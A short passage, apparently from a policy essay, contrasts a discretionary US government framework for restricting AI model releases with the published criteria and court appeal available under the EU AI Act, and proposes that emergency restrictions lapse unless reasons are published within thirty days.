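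This approach leaves developers with more uncertainty than any of the others. A developer cannot know in advance whether it may release a model, what evidence would satisfy the government or how long a withdrawal would last. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information. Designation under the AI Act also relies on officials' judgement, but the Commission must apply published criteria, list the models and consider new evidence from the provider. The provider can also challenge the decision in court. The US government could adopt similar safeguards and still act quickly in an emergency. For example, a restriction could take effect immediately but lapse unless the government published its reasons within thirty days.
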